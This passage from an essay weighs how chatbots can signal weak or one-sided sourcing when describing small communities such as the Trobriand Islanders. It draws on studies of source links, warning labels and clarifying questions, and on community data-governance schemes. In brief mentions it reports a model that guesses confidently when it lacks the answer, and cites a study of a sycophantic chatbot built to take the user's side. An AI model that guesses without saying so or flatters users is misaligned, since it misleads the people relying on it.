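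The experiment measured only opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether anyone would have gone on to check. But Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest a reason to avoid percentages. Some took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, how closely the answer followed its source, or that the system had already double-checked. A chatbot could report 95 percent confidence that it had summarized Malinowski correctly, and a reader could easily take this to mean that Malinowski was right. A note such as "Three sources, one by an islander" is harder to misread.

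### Source links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

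| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Links were the only addition that helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

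Yet 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong. Since so many readers won't open a source, they should be able to see in the notice itself whether an islander wrote the source.

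Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave population figures that didn't fit its conclusion. People agreed with these answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had planned this comparison but hadn't controlled which answers contradicted themselves, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that readers notice a visible conflict, which is some support for showing them where accounts differ.

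### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots already display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. These notices are the same for every answer, and such warnings seem to have little effect on behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they still felt about as sure that they were right and about as willing to make amends. Flattery may be harder to resist than a false claim about necklaces, so a warning might work better for factual answers.

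Making people acknowledge a warning doesn't guarantee that it will work either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers worked with AI-written versions of their own opinions. Those who had to click through a pop-up about how AI tends to change people's writing were not reliably more likely to edit the AI's text or less likely to prefer it to their own. An islander who writes about a feast with a chatbot's help might ignore such a warning too.

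In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire because some readers take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is a survey of 52 people, and its main measure looks unreliable because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who had seen one in bold.

### Marking every small group as obscure

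A developer might decide to add a hedge to every answer about a small community. This would waste most of what the hedge could tell the reader. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about such communities. For 50 of them it has several independent sources and gets 40 right, and for the other 50 it has one old source and gets 20 right. If all 100 answers carry the same hedge, the reader can only assume that each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If only the thinly sourced answers carry it, the reader can expect 80 percent without the hedge and 40 percent with it. (These numbers are invented.)

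Such hedges can also be insulting. "Little is known about the Trobriands" is false, because tens of thousands of islanders know a great deal about them. "I found little writing by Trobriand Islanders" correctly describes the gap as one in the system's sources.

Notices that appear only on answers about small peoples could make those peoples look obscure, even if the notices are accurate. A developer could avoid this by giving the same kinds of details for every people, so that an answer about French weddings would come with a line about its many French sources. But readers who see a notice every time may stop reading it. A notice whose contents vary should hold their attention better than a fixed warning, but a developer would have to test that.

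Refusing to answer avoids inventing customs, but it also leaves the community out. Alcoff's theorist, who lectured on architecture to avoid speaking for others, left them out too. A student who gets a refusal will probably use the next search result, which may be the cruise company's page. It would usually be better to give a short answer, state its limits and link to something an islander wrote, unless the islanders keep the subject private.

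### Documentation that stays with the developer

Researchers have had a way to document the sources of language data since 2018, when Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements. A data statement records why someone collected a dataset, which varieties of a language it contains, who the speakers or writers were, and when and where they produced the text. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups.

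A data statement contains much of what a coverage notice needs, but it is usually written for other developers and rarely reaches the student. It also describes a whole dataset, so a line about billions of web pages can't show that three of them concern quarrels over Trobriand gardens. A model card has the same limitation because it can report one good average across many languages and peoples. The leading companies also increasingly disclose nothing about their training data.

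A retrieval system could avoid some of these problems by storing a short data statement with each document and displaying it whenever it uses that document. Somebody would still have to write the statements, because most web pages don't identify the author's community.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar culture

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that no model will ever know every culture, so developers should teach models to cope with unfamiliar ones. A model with this competence recognizes that customs vary, notices when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and then asks or says so.

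Saha and colleagues explain the idea with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns how two pairs of friends talk, then cuts the cable and answers in place of the friends on the far island. Then a newcomer asks to speak to a different friend on that island. The octopus could reply that the friend isn't there, which would be false and would leave the newcomer without any service. Or it could imitate the people it already knows, much as a model fills gaps with customs from better-documented groups. The researchers would like it to notice that this pair talks differently, keep the conversation going and learn quickly.

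Their measure of the first ability, which they call variational awareness, uses entropy. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. Asked which side people drive on, with no country named, a well-informed model should be unsure:

−(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92 bits

Once the user names Kenya, the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, should fall to nearly zero. Saha and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 25 questions and five countries. Naming the country made the model more certain on only 24 percent of questions for Iran and 48 percent for India and the United States.

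The measure would need to change before anyone used it for barely observed communities. If a model has learned nothing about Velamo, naming the island should not reduce its uncertainty. A model that becomes certain when given the name would score well on the measure even while inventing customs.

Models also have trouble recognizing what is specific to a culture. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o searched book reviews for culture-specific expressions such as "topper", an Indian term for the best student in a class. It found 65 percent of them, but about half of the expressions it flagged were not culture-specific.

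Asking the user works best when the user belongs to the culture. An islander could explain how a village settles quarrels, but the student is asking because they don't know. It can still help to ask whether the student means the kula in Malinowski's time or today.

Such questions have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a group dinner. Half of them first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by going over budget.

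| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the AI's questions felt better understood and checked less. They were also more likely to accept an error about something the AI had asked about (60 percent) than an error about something else (43 percent). A student who has just told a chatbot "today, please" may therefore be less likely to notice that the answer still describes 1916.

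### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and revise them periodically. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct the model to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond what it knows. They rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Their guidance on groups deals mainly with hateful content and unequal treatment.

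In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance and to convey no more confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which is more relevant to describing small communities.

OpenAI's ranking sorts answers by whether they are right, so it has no separate category for a right answer that rests on a single visitor's book. A model could follow the ranking perfectly and still give the textbook account of the kula with full confidence. Models also don't always follow such guidelines. GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it lacks the answer, although OpenAI's ranking places giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

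### Who controls the description

Even a perfect notice would leave the developer in control of what the answer contains. Indigenous groups and researchers have developed several ways to give communities some of that control.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance was responding to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles are that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data about a sacred site can meet all four FAIR principles and still harm the people who look after the site.

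Local Contexts, an organization founded by Jane Anderson and Kim Christen, offers labels that communities can adapt and attach to records held by museums and archives. A label might name the community a recording comes from, state that only women should hear it, or state that nobody should sell it. In 2018 the Library of Congress added such labels to recordings an American anthropologist made of Passamaquoddy people in Maine in 1890. The Passamaquoddy wrote the labels partly in their own language.

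The labels are requests rather than licenses, and they work only if people read them. A search tool could show a label next to a quotation. Training doesn't keep the label attached to the text, because the model retains only adjusted numerical weights, and a crawler may well have dropped the label before training starts.

Some communities build their own systems. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition that in ten days collected about 300 hours of recordings of people reading Māori aloud. It used the recordings to train software that transcribes the language. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than its owner, so its Kaitiakitanga License limits how others can use it. Its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, is the guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), a podcast episode about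 what goes wrong when large companies bring their own tools to Indigenous languages.

Te Hiku's software transcribes speech and doesn't answer questions about Māori life, so it is only a partial model for solving the student's problem. Nearly 900,000 people in New Zealand identify as Māori, and they have publicly funded broadcasters. Trobriand Islanders would find it much harder to build something similar.

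### A design in four layers

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) proposes a way to combine such measures in four layers for the Hakka, a people with their own language and several million members in Taiwan. The last column of the table applies these layers to the Trobriands.

| Layer | What Chang proposes | Applied to the kula |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Record the place, period and community behind each text | Store an essay with its author's village and the year |
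| Model | Keep these distinctions in the answer and express uncertainty | Write "in this village", not "Trobrianders" |
| Service | Make the system useful for real tasks | Put the notice and a link to the essay beside the answer |
| Governance | Let the community authorize, correct and withdraw material | Let islanders correct an answer or remove the essay |

The layers depend on each other. Labels on the essay are useless if the model drops them, and islanders can't correct an answer they never see. Adding retrieval alone isn't enough either. Chang also cites experiments in which giving models search results improved their factual scores but not how familiar with a culture they seemed, and sometimes led to more stereotypes.

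Chang presents no data on whether this proposal works, but does predict that communities with real authority over evaluation will find and fix more of the errors that matter. Researchers could test this by comparing systems where communities have that authority with systems where they don't. The Hakka are also an easier case than most, since Taiwan has a government ministry for Hakka affairs. When an essay is withdrawn, a developer can delete it from a search collection within minutes but can't reliably remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

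### Disputes over speaking, paying and withholding

Choosing who reviews an account on behalf of "the community" is contentious. Chang warns that recognized experts and speakers of dominant varieties may crowd out everyone else. In the Trobriands, for example, a panel of senior men who were experts on the kula might have approved Malinowski's account even though it paid little attention to the bundles of banana leaves that women exchange after a death. In *Women of Value, Men of Renown* (1976), the anthropologist Annette Weiner showed that these exchanges were central to Trobriand society. Chang suggests recording disagreements between reviewers as information about the community, which would also supply the "accounts differ" part of a notice.

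Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Suppose two members of a community each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 answers and earn $30 an hour. That takes 100 hours and costs $3,000, or $15 million for 5,000 communities, which a large AI company could afford. But if several companies together release 16 models a year and have each one reviewed separately, every community will have to supply 1,600 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job. (These numbers are invented too.) Companies could share one set of reviewed answers, but models might then learn those answers and still be wrong on other questions.

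The hardest dispute is between including more of what communities know and respecting their right to withhold it. Chang wants Hakka to be more useful in everyday digital life, which requires recordings and texts. Te Hiku has reason to be careful with Māori recordings, but it controls only its own collection. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than 1,300 hours of audio it had labeled as Māori.

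Chatbots will also still describe a community that withholds its writing. If the Trobrianders keep their own writing out of training and search, the student will still get an answer, based on what visitors wrote. The islanders could publish a short account for outsiders and keep the rest to themselves. A search tool could then put that account first.

This works only if the islanders agree on what to publish. Suppose one islander puts an essay about a ceremony online and the elders object. The CARE principles emphasize the authority of the group, while copyright normally belongs to the author. A developer in California is badly placed to decide between the islander and the elders, and if it drops the essay to be safe, the chatbot will go back to relying on Malinowski.
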